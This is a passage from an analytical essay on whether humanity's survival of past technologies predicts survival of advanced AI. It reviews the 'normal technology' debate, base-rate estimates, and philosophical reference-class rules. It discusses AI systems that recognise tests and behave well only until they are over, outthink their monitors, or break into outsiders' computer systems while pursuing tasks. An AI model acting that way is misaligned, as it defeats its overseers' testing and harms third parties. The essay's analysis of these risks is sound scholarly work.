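The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer apply. They also think careless adopters matter more than careful ones. Shortly before they wrote, an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owners briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode suggests that companies don't always test their systems carefully, but little depended on Grok, so it doesn't show that they can't learn from low-stakes mistakes.

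*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the choice of reference class. It accepts that AI may change the economy slowly, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, because slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than about what they are adopting. It also acknowledges that many past predictions of a sharp break were wrong, but argues that relying entirely on that record would mean concluding that no change can ever be greater than all earlier ones. The essay puts AI in a class of its own because earlier tools helped people to think, while AI does some of the thinking itself.

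The point about past predictions refutes only someone who is certain that AI will be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would give up that presumption given specific evidence against it, and a long run of false alarms is a reason to ask for such evidence. The claim about thinking is also incomplete. A pocket calculator does some of its owner's thinking and is harmless, so anyone making the claim has to explain why doing much more of it would be dangerous.

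Elmore suggests that "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe AI as accurately as "technology" does, and she sees no reason to prefer "technology" unless it improves the forecast. She also rejects the reassurance that the world has never ended before, because it has ended for most of the species that ever lived.

Her two alternative labels affect the count very differently. Calling AI a weapon shortens the list of past cases but leaves the extinction rate at zero, because humanity has survived every weapon too. Calling it an alien mind leaves no past cases, because humans have never met one, so the nearest evidence is what happened to other animals when humans arrived.

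### Concessions on both sides

In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). One side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while the other expects gradual gains like those from earlier technologies. But Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They conclude that training alone can't make AI safe and that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

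The journalist Derek Thompson took up the dispute in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He considers it normal for a new technology to create financial bubbles, destroy some jobs and create others, and go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up. It may also start an arms race between attackers and defenders that settles down without destroying the world. He finds that the economic evidence so far fits this pattern, but that a technology able to improve itself would have no precedent, since even technologies that changed the world, such as cars, did not improve themselves.

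Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after their essay. They explained that their argument from slow adoption is about jobs and economic growth. Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

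Kapoor and Narayanan also contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of the bomb, at enormous cost, because it depends on enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue for strengthening society's defences instead of restricting AI models.

In Bostrom's account, the atomic bomb was a gray ball rather than a black one because bomb material is scarce. If AI has no equivalent constraint, humanity's survival of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence about AI, even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about policy.

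### Acting on its own goals

A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it or makes a mistake, and the people in charge of it usually want to live. An AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, can cause harm that nobody chose. Freitas-Groff thinks this best explains how a human-made danger could be much greater than natural ones. It is difficult to kill everyone by accident, but it would be easier for an AI agent that kept trying.

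This difference affects the outcome because there may be no person in a position to decide not to act. In several tests during 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke into real organizations' computer systems while pursuing tasks people had set them. The damage was far from catastrophic, and the problem appeared before anyone had given the agents much more power, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But tests are supposed to limit the harm from mistakes, and these mistakes affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

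The danger an agent poses to humanity depends on how its abilities compare with those of the people trying to stop it, not just on whether it has goals. Wolves and locusts pursue goals of their own, but people have mostly been able to outwit them.

### Outthinking its operators

Narayanan and Kapoor consider power, the ability to change one's surroundings, more important than intelligence. They doubt that a scale of intelligence makes sense, and they reject the picture of AI overtaking humans on one. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, although their biology has hardly changed, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it. On this basis they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events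 or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project answers by citing a 2017 paper that jokingly uses similar reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. In the joke, size has no single scale because it could mean height, weight or volume, and a person standing on a train is taller than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The group also sees no reason why the best people alive today should mark the limit of ability, since each generation tends to break the previous one's records.

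*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in AI strengthens both sides. Its example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human no longer contributed anything.

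Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because it rewards fast calculation. In response, the essay cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before an AI system reached about 90%, and mathematics, where OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. These results show that human ability is not an upper limit on AI performance, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could defeat the people in charge of it, who control its computers and can use other AI systems to monitor it.

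If AI can outthink its operators, however, that difference from earlier technologies affects the outcome, because most safeguards depend on somebody noticing when a system goes wrong. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with security against a foreign intelligence service. A good password stops most thieves but not a determined state, and spy agencies also have to worry about their own employees' loyalty.

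The possibility of deception especially weakens the argument that unsafe systems will fail their early tests. Suppose a system must pass three independent tests, each of which catches 90% of dangerous systems. Only 1 dangerous system in 1,000 passes all three. But if 1 dangerous system in 10 recognizes tests and behaves well until they are over, all of those pass, and the share that escapes detection rises to just over 1 in 10. Adding more tests of the same kind barely lowers that share.

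Earlier technologies could surprise the people who tested them, but could not deceive them. The lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would have behaved the same way whether or not its designers were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour, and that better AI also helps to detect deception. In the example, these methods would have to catch the one in ten that the tests miss.

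### Improving itself

The AI Futures Project says its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about AI self-improvement. Its members expect rapid progress without a sudden jump, and compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own improved successors by 2028.

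In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI. For example, new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organizations, and these take time no matter who designs them. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

Self-improvement sets AI apart from most earlier technologies, but that difference alone has little bearing on whether humanity survives it. People have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and AI developers already rely on AI. Self-improvement matters to survival if AI's abilities grow faster than people can test them, or if the system in use is no longer the one that passed the tests.

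Factories and hospitals have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can make full use of a new AI system. According to the AI Futures Project, AI companies face few such delays in their own research, because they are lightly regulated and very skilled at using their own models. These obstacles may therefore slow AI's effect on the economy much more than they slow the growth of its abilities.

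### Leaving no second try

Unsafe coal mines and meatpacking plants killed many workers, but other people survived to learn from the deaths and change the rules. The AI Futures Project fears that humanity may get "exactly one chance" with advanced AI.

The lack of a second try after extinction can't show that AI is more likely than other technologies to cause extinction, because the same is true of any technology that causes it. An all-out nuclear war might not have left humanity a second try either, and so far humanity has avoided one.

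Much of the good record of ordinary technologies comes from fixing them after something went wrong. Nobody can fix an extinction afterwards, so past repairs are reassuring about AI only if smaller failures come first, have the same causes as the fatal one, and lead people to act in time. That depends largely on how else AI differs from ordinary technologies. A system that could hide its faults, or that improved very quickly, might give little warning.

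### Other classes that AI could belong to

If these differences matter more than the fact that AI is a technology, another reference class may fit AI better. Freitas-Groff collected several alternatives and estimated a fifty-year figure for each. The first row shows his estimate for threatening inventions, for comparison.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
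| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, from the Jeffreys formula | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0–58.5% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that AI kills eight billion people | 0.07% | 0–0.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.056% |

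Freitas-Groff gives the mean for species as 6.7% in his summary but 8.2% in the body of his report. His summary also gives a maximum of 0.1% for AI systems, which appears to be the ten-year figure. His highest yearly estimate, 0.0104%, comes to about 0.5% over fifty years.

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. AI could belong with them because people have argued that it might cause extinction too. Freitas-Groff adds that extinction is hard to bring about whatever the cause, since nearly everyone has to die at around the same time. No human extinction has ever happened, so the risk estimates for these threats are not ordinary base rates. They come from physical calculations and assumptions about the distribution of deadly events. The highest estimate, 0.056%, comes from extending a curve for bioterrorism up to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff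 thinks this class probably gives too low a figure for AI, mainly because accidental dangers don't pursue goals.

He finds AI systems to date uninformative about extinction, though they sound like the most natural class. In his 2023 data, at most a few dozen incidents involved AI systems killing people. He fitted several curves to the death tolls, and none passed a statistical test of fit. Only one type of curve, which allows for rare but enormous disasters, gave a yearly chance of extinction above zero, at 0.07%. That estimate therefore comes more from the choice of curve than from anything AI has done.

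The incident rate for this class also depends on what counts as a case, which could be a company, a patent or a research article. Freitas-Groff looked for critical incidents, meaning those that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests. About 0.03% of all AI companies founded since 1982 had one on record, compared with 11% of major AI companies, a rate more than 300 times higher.

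The figures for products measure defects, which are much less serious than extinctions. For example, 58.5% of car models are recalled within fifty years, but only 8.2% are recalled over a risk of death. About a third of new drugs had a safety problem after approval, and 1.4% left the market because of one. Recall rates also depend on how cautious a society is, since stricter regulators find more defects. Manufacturers can also repair the cars they recall, a second chance that extinction would rule out.

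Freitas-Groff also asked how much of the world's resources AI might come to control, since people could lose power without dying out. For this question he added governments and corporations, which combine many minds and are in a sense more intelligent than any one person. Their weighted mean is 20%, compared with 6% for newly intelligent species. If a permanent loss of control counts as a failure, these classes should therefore give higher figures than those for extinction. However, the comparison with governments is loose because governments consist of people.

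### What happened when humans arrived

The class of newly intelligent species has the highest extinction figures and is the nearest thing to a record of "alien minds". In its central case, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans reached them, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE.

However, the estimate depends on which other intelligent species are in the class with humans. There are eight species of great ape, including humans. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so he divides the loss by eight to get an average of 6.25% per great ape species. Dividing it among about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also divides by genus, the next level up in biological classification, using four great ape genera and 72 primate genera.

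| Loss following the spread of humans | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Choosing how many apes to include is the same kind of choice as dividing nuclear technology into separate bombs, but it changes the disaster rate. Including more apes spreads one disaster over more cases, which here lowers the rate by a factor of 450, whereas dividing inventions more finely only lengthens a list without any disasters.

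The average over all primates is the right figure for predicting the effect of a randomly chosen primate, but it is a poor guide to advanced AI, which by definition equals or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Lemurs don't belong in the reference class for advanced AI, just as hair clips don't belong in a class of dangerous inventions.

The case for including chimpanzees is stronger. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A large lead in intelligence doesn't always bring control, so counting only humans selects the one case in which it did. But humans could plan, cooperate and accumulate knowledge far better than any earlier animal, and people expect advanced AI to have those abilities.

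Even the 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the many animals it counts all faced the same newcomer, humans. The record therefore contains one clear case of what a newly dominant species does to others, not one for every extinct animal. The figure also depends on which animals are counted. The projected loss for all mammals is less than a third of the loss for megafauna, and it isn't obvious that eight billion humans spread over every continent are more like mammoths than rats.

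The megafauna also took about 36,000 years to disappear. To get a fifty-year figure, Freitas-Groff had to assume how fast AI would act compared with humans. If it acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause no extinctions in fifty years, and the estimate would be zero. If its effects depended on the amount of computation it performed, fifty years could be enough for the full effect. He gives weight to both possibilities, so the mean of 6.7% depends partly on a guess about AI's speed.

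Freitas-Groff also considers whether the causes are too different to compare. People killed animals by hunting them and spreading disease, and an AI might do neither. He replies that both are examples of a species using its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. He leans towards thinking the species figures are too low for AI, but accepts that they could be too high because people design AI. This second possibility deserves considerable weight, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety depends on people testing AI, restricting what it can reach and switching it off, and mammoths could do none of these things to humans.

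Data on mammals brought to islands suggest that a newcomer's aims matter as well as its abilities. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no effect.

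## Philosophers' rules for choosing a reference class

Advanced AI has something in common with almost anything, so pointing out what it shares with the other members of a class, as people usually do, isn't enough to justify putting it there. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing a class, mostly with medicine, insurance and court cases in mind.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

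Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well enough for an insurer, who has records of many people.

For advanced AI, the rule leads from technologies to digital technologies, then to kinds of AI, and finally to a class containing only advanced AI. That last class has no record, so one has to use a wider class. How much wider depends on what counts as "reliable", a word the philosopher Alan Hájek criticized as vague in 2007.

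Suppose one forecaster calls a clean record reliable if its 1% upper bound rules out any risk above 20% per case. That takes 21 cases, so the list of 24 general-purpose technologies is long enough. A second forecaster wants to rule out any risk above 5%, which takes 90 cases, and so has to use a wider class. By the rule of succession, the first forecaster estimates the risk at 3.8% and the second at 1.1% or less. The stricter standard leads to a lower estimate only because a longer list without disasters always gives a lower one. Narrowing the class raises the estimate, even though nobody has learned anything bad about the technologies that remain.

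Hájek also objects that several classes may be equally narrow, and that narrowness may not put classes in order at all. A class is clearly narrower than a larger class that contains it. But "software" and "inventions with military uses" only overlap, and advanced AI belongs to both. Counting members isn't a useful way to compare their narrowness. Inventions patented on the first Tuesday of March are fewer than computer programs, but they are no better a guide to AI.

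The mathematician James Franklin addresses the problem of the Tuesday patents in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010). He accepts Reichenbach's rule as long as nobody narrows a class by an irrelevant attribute. This improves the rule, but choosing a class now requires deciding which attributes are relevant. The unamended rule still has supporters, including the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Williamson criticizes him for relying on it in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022).

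### When nobody has data on the overlap

Under Franklin's version of the rule, the ideal class contains everything that shares all the relevant features of the case, but that class is often empty or too small to use. He quotes an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has figures on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of how likely Jones is to be a millionaire unsolved. Averaging the two figures to get 50% would be a guess, since the true share among Texan philosophers could be almost anything.

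Advanced AI is in the same position as Jones. It belongs to two classes with very different records, inventions and more capable newcomers, and nobody has a record of things that people built that were more capable than their builders.

*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* is more hopeful than Franklin, arguing that one can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion from two classes even without precise figures for their overlap. Sometimes the counts provide the missing information, as in a puzzle that *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) borrows from the literature on legal evidence. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three were Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether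 he is classed as an attendee, a scout or a Canadian. But since only 10 people paid, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid must include someone who is both, so Alfred paid.

The puzzle has an answer with these numbers, although it is meant to have none. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only people numbering ten paid in total, so someone must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred could be both, so he certainly paid. None of the three percentages was a good guide, and the answer came from how the classes overlap. For AI, the corresponding fact would be whether people can still control what they build when it is more capable than they are, which a count of past inventions can't show.

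### Salmon's homogeneous class

The philosopher Wesley Salmon had a stricter standard. Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, calls a class homogeneous for some outcome if no property divides it into parts where the outcome has different probabilities. In symbols, a class A is homogeneous for an outcome B if

P(B given A and C) = P(B given A)

for every admissible property C. Tosses of a fair coin are a good example. Looking only at tosses made on Sundays, or at tosses that follow two tails, leaves the chance of heads at one half. Men aged fifty are not homogeneous for survival, because separating those with tuberculosis from the rest produces two different death rates.

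The word "admissible" is there because some properties would divide any class. Having landed heads splits the coin tosses perfectly, but it only restates the outcome. Salmon also excludes properties that depend on the outcome in less obvious ways. In one of his examples, a town's newspaper reports each fatal accident the next day. The issues dated two days before those reports all came out before the accidents and pick out the accident days quite accurately, but nobody could identify these issues until after the accidents.

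This restriction matters for the survival record because people sometimes describe the technologies in it as ones that society learned to manage. A technology belongs to that class only if things have already gone well. Putting advanced AI in that class, or among technologies that got out of hand, therefore assumes the conclusion.

Whether "technology" is homogeneous for human extinction depends on what "probability of extinction" means. If it means the share of past cases that ended in extinction, the class is homogeneous, but only in a way that Salmon calls trivial. No technology has caused human extinction, so however the class is divided, the share in every part is zero. "Weapon" and "invention patented on a Tuesday" are homogeneous for the same reason, so homogeneity in this sense gives no reason to prefer one class to another.

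If the probability is meant to be the underlying chance of disaster, "technology" is clearly too broad a reference class, because it includes both hair clips and nuclear arsenals. Splitting the class by how much energy an invention can release, or by whether it can copy itself, would separate riskier inventions from safer ones.

"Threatening invention" is closer to homogeneous, but nobody can show that it is fully homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out that homogeneity requires the rate to stay the same under every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data could verify it. With data on coin tosses or patients, one can at least try some divisions and see whether the rate changes, but with a record of zero disasters, this check is uninformative because the observed rate is zero however one divides the class.

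A class can also have a perfect record for a reason its name doesn't mention. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon 1971) gives the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and never becomes pregnant. Every man who does this avoids pregnancy, but not because of the pills. Suppose the pills are dummies and a thousand men have taken them. Someone who knew only that a thousand people had taken the pills and none had become pregnant might recommend them to a woman. Humanity's survival record would be misleading in the same way if past inventions were survivable because they were weak and the next one is more powerful.

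### Goodman's grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the form of an inductive argument can't guarantee that the argument is good. He invented a colour word, "grue". With 2030 as the example date, something is grue if it is green and people examine it before 2030, or if it is blue and they don't.

An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. From these observations, the same form of argument supports both the prediction that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green and the conflicting prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

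Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, and would find the date in that definition suspicious.

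Goodman called words like "green" projectible, meaning that past cases support predictions about new ones. Hempel (1968) similarly argued in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* that only some predicates are fit to appear in statistical laws.

A class of technologies can easily go wrong in the same way. For example, we could define a "techteroid" as either an invention that people complete before 2030 or an asteroid 100 kilometres wide that hits the Earth in 2030 or later. Humanity has met an enormous number of techteroids and survived them all. By the rule of succession, a techteroid that arrives in 2031 is almost certainly harmless. The count and the arithmetic are correct, but any techteroid that arrives in 2031 would be an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

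The same trick can make AI look dangerous. If "usurper" means any species that wiped out its rivals before 2030 or any advanced AI that people build afterwards, then every past usurper wiped out its rivals, but that record is no evidence about AI.

Goodman himself distinguished good predicates from bad ones by their history. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in many predictions. This rule excludes techteroids and usurpers. However, people have also long used "technology", "weapon" and "species" in predictions, so we can't use entrenchment to choose among the classes that people actually propose for AI.

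Techteroids fail as a reference class because the members change in kind exactly where the record stops. Critics of the survival argument think "technology" will fail in the same way, because the word has so far covered tools that people operate and would now have to cover systems that act on their own. Defenders can answer that someone could have said this about almost any major invention. The first steam engines, radios and nuclear reactors each did something no earlier tool had done, and humanity survived them. This is a good reply to someone who says only that AI is new, but not to a critic who can explain how the new feature would remove what kept the earlier cases safe.

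### Choosing a class by statistics

Lawyers have a practical reason to want a rule, because each side can choose the reference class that helps its case. In an example from the law professor Edward Cheng, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their normal risk is low, while the company will compare her with smokers. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her, so it would provide no statistics.

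In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes treating the choice of a reference class as a problem of model selection, like choosing which curve to fit to data points. A very broad class is like a straight line, which may miss a real pattern, while a very narrow one is like a very wiggly curve, which follows every accident of the data and predicts new points badly. Statisticians have formulas for balancing these two risks, and Cheng would have courts use them to decide which side's class is better.

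According to Franklin, the formula Cheng has in mind is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, or something like it:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates to estimate, and L is the probability of the observed data when those rates fit it as well as possible. Lower scores are better. A finer division usually fits better, which lowers the second term, but each extra rate adds 2 to the score.

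Suppose 25 of 200 people have cancer. Of the 100 who smoke, 20 have cancer, compared with 5 of the 100 who don't. Of the 100 who own blue handbags, 13 have cancer, compared with 12 of the 100 who don't.

| Grouping of the 200 people | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody together | 1 | 152.7 |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 2 | 143.8 |
| Handbag owners and non-owners | 2 | 154.7 |

Common sense suggests that adding a separate rate is worthwhile for smokers but not for handbag owners, and a court can now support that judgment with a calculation.

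Because humanity has survived every invention so far, any way of dividing the inventions into classes fits the record perfectly. If all past inventions share one rate, the best-fitting rate is zero, the probability of the observed record is 1, and the score is 2. Separating bombs from hair clips gives two rates of zero and a score of 4. Dividing the inventions into nine categories gives a score of 18. AIC therefore favors the widest class, whatever the inventions are. The theory behind the formula doesn't cover rates of exactly zero, but a different formula wouldn't help much, because when the outcome never varies, outcomes alone can't show which features affect it.

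Applying Cheng's method properly would require a list of technologies, some that destroyed their makers and some that didn't, with the features of each. One could substitute a less severe outcome, such as killing a million people, and the method would find classes that predict it. But cigarettes and cars would then heavily influence the result, and the features that make a product deadly to its users may have little to do with whether an invention could kill everyone.

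We could also pool inventions with other kinds of case. For example, we could combine nine categories of invention that had no disasters with the spread of humans, which was a disaster for the animals already there. A single rate for all ten cases scores 8.5, while separate rates for inventions and newcomers get a better score of 4, so the formula correctly distinguishes the two. But advanced AI would be both an invention and a newcomer, and none of the ten cases is both. The calculation therefore doesn't settle which rate applies to AI, which is the same problem as with Jones the Texan philosopher.

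Cheng limits the proposal to court cases. Nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to choose between the two classes that the parties put forward. A forecast about AI has no judge, and any number of parties can propose classes. Franklin also disputes the preference for simple models. Some successful statistical methods have very many parameters, and he thinks they predict well because they are smooth, meaning that similar cases get similar estimates.

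Franklin himself suggests choosing features first. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, which one can learn by measuring the correlation or from prior knowledge. The case of Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler, illustrates the use of prior knowledge. To estimate how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips through Kennedy Airport in New York, a court used the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught there. It ignored his job as a toll collector, which anyone could tell was irrelevant without doing a study.

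Correlation can't show which features matter in the survival record, because the outcome never varies. Claims about which features matter have to come from knowledge of how technologies cause harm. Franklin would test such knowledge by cross-examination or a committee of experts, not by a formula. He thinks people's prior beliefs are often sound but tend to give too much weight to very rare disasters. That is a reason to distrust anyone's first impression of AI, though people who overestimate the likelihood of plane crashes may not do the same for something that has never happened.

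### Hájek's two problems

Hájek divides the reference class problem into a metaphysical question and an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what the probability of an event really is when different classes give different figures. The epistemological question is which of those figures a person should rely on.

Hájek thinks the first question has an answer. He treats "the probability of A given B" as the basic idea, whereas textbooks usually start with the unconditional probability of A and then define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). On this view, John Smith has no unconditional probability of living another year. He has one probability given his age, another given where he lives and another given his illness. These can differ without contradicting each other, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and fifty from another.

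Likewise, the chance of disaster could be tiny for a technology and large for something more capable than its makers, and both figures could be correct. People who call AI a technology and people who call it an alien mind may therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about what to do.

A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system still has to act on some figure, and knowing that many are correct doesn't tell it which to use. Hájek concedes that this second problem remains. The obvious rule, to use the probability given everything one knows, doesn't help with advanced AI, because everything known about it, taken together, describes only advanced AI, and that class has no record.

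### Why Bayesians do not escape

Many people hope to avoid the problem by treating probability as a degree of belief. Bayesians, who do this and revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, don't claim that there is a true frequency of AI disasters to find. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief too.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 3% of some population have a heart attack within ten years. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient from that population should be 3% confident that the patient will have one. If the doctor also knows that the patient has diabetes and is an athlete, there are several classes with different rates, and the doctor still has to work out how confident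 to be.

Hájek presents the choice as a dilemma. One option, which de Finetti took, is to allow any degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. This avoids the reference class problem, but as Devanesan observes, it also allows someone to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they are 1% sure that it won't. Beliefs with so few constraints are a poor guide to action. The other option is to require beliefs to fit the evidence, including the known frequencies, but then one has to say which frequencies, and that is the reference class problem again.

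Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk, 5% and 0.6%, both follow by Bayes' theorem from the same prior and the same history. They differ only because the first treats categories of technology as equal cases and the second treats single inventions as equal cases. Choosing between categories and inventions is choosing a reference class, though a Bayesian would call it a judgement of exchangeability.

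A more thorough Bayesian could avoid choosing a single class by starting with beliefs about how each feature affects the risk. This method is better because it lets other people see the important assumptions, but it still requires a belief about how the features interact. Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. The effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm, and unless somebody knows how the drugs interact, there is no rational way to choose a figure. The same problem arises when combining the effects of being human-made and being more capable than humans.

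Devanesan accepts that people routinely form reasonably accurate beliefs about single cases, since daily life would be unsafe if they didn't. But in daily life, people find out quickly and often when they have misjudged something.

### Many predictions and one

Roth and Tolbert have shown that the problem is much less serious for people who make many predictions. A hospital might have two computer models that predict which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks of discharge. Both models' predictions are right on average for every group that anybody has checked, including men, women, diabetics and the over-seventies. Yet the models often disagree about individual patients, so the hospital seems to have to choose between them arbitrarily.

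It doesn't, because the disagreements themselves form a new class:

1. Collect all the patients for whom the first model's prediction is much higher than the second's. Do the same for those for whom it is much lower, and take the larger group.
2. Find out what share of that group actually came back. Suppose the first model predicted 30% on average, the second predicted 10%, and the true figure was 28%.
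3. The second model is clearly wrong about this group, so raise its predictions there. This makes it more accurate overall.
4. Repeat until the models rarely disagree by much.

The process can't go on for long, because each correction reduces a model's error by at least a certain amount and the error can't fall below zero. In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, getting two fairly good models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records, which is practical for a large health system.

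Step 2 fails for advanced AI because it requires a large group of cases on which the forecasters disagree, and someone to observe how those cases turn out. Two forecasters who argue about extinction from AI disagree about one case, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to correct the mistaken model.

The guarantee also allows this kind of dispute. Suppose two forecasters estimate the risk from each of 500 technologies and agree about all of them except advanced AI, which one puts at 1% and the other at 50%. They agree on 99.8% of cases, well above the 95% in the example, so by the method's standard they have no disagreement left to resolve. Roth and Tolbert say that their approach doesn't solve the problem for a single individual.

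For smaller failures, advanced AI won't be a single case, because many companies will build many systems. A company could predict how often its AI agents will exceed their instructions, check the predictions against millions of tasks, and correct its predictive models as the hospital does. But extinction can happen only once, whichever system causes it. The systems may also share so much of their design and training that a thousand of them provide little more evidence than one.

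### Features that bear on the outcome

The rules differ, but each works only if the features that define a class affect the outcome. Statistics can help identify those features when outcomes vary, but every outcome in the survival record is the same, so anyone who proposes a class has to explain why its defining features matter.

"Technology" is a poor reference class by this standard if it means anything people have made, which includes both hair clips and hydrogen bombs. It is a better one if it means something more specific, such as inventions that can be tested before anyone depends on them, or inventions that need human operators who want to live. Each of these properties is a reason why an invention might be survivable, and each gives a different list of past cases. For example, a list of dangers that operators held back would include nuclear weapons but not bicycles.

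People who class AI with invasive species need to give the same kind of explanation. Mammoths died out because they could not stop humans from killing them faster than they could breed, not because humans were new or strange to them. The comparison is useful to the extent that advanced AI could gain similar power over people, and calling it an alien mind does not show that it could.

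## What forecasting practice teaches about choosing and combining classes

Professional forecasters have to choose reference classes whether or not philosophers agree on a rule, and in some fields they soon find out if they chose badly. An outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself, such as the plan and the obstacles. Psychologists have good evidence that people rely too much on the inside view, but that evidence comes from tasks like writing essays and building railways, and forecasters disagree about whether it applies to AI.

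### Evidence for the outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. After a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from that stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team dropped the subject and finished the curriculum about eight years later.

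Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* and argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The expert's first estimate was in the same range as everyone else's, although he already knew about the other teams.

Experiments support this anecdote. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

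In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. Others also had to describe how the new assignment might follow the same pattern.

| Before predicting | Days predicted | Days taken | Average error in either direction |
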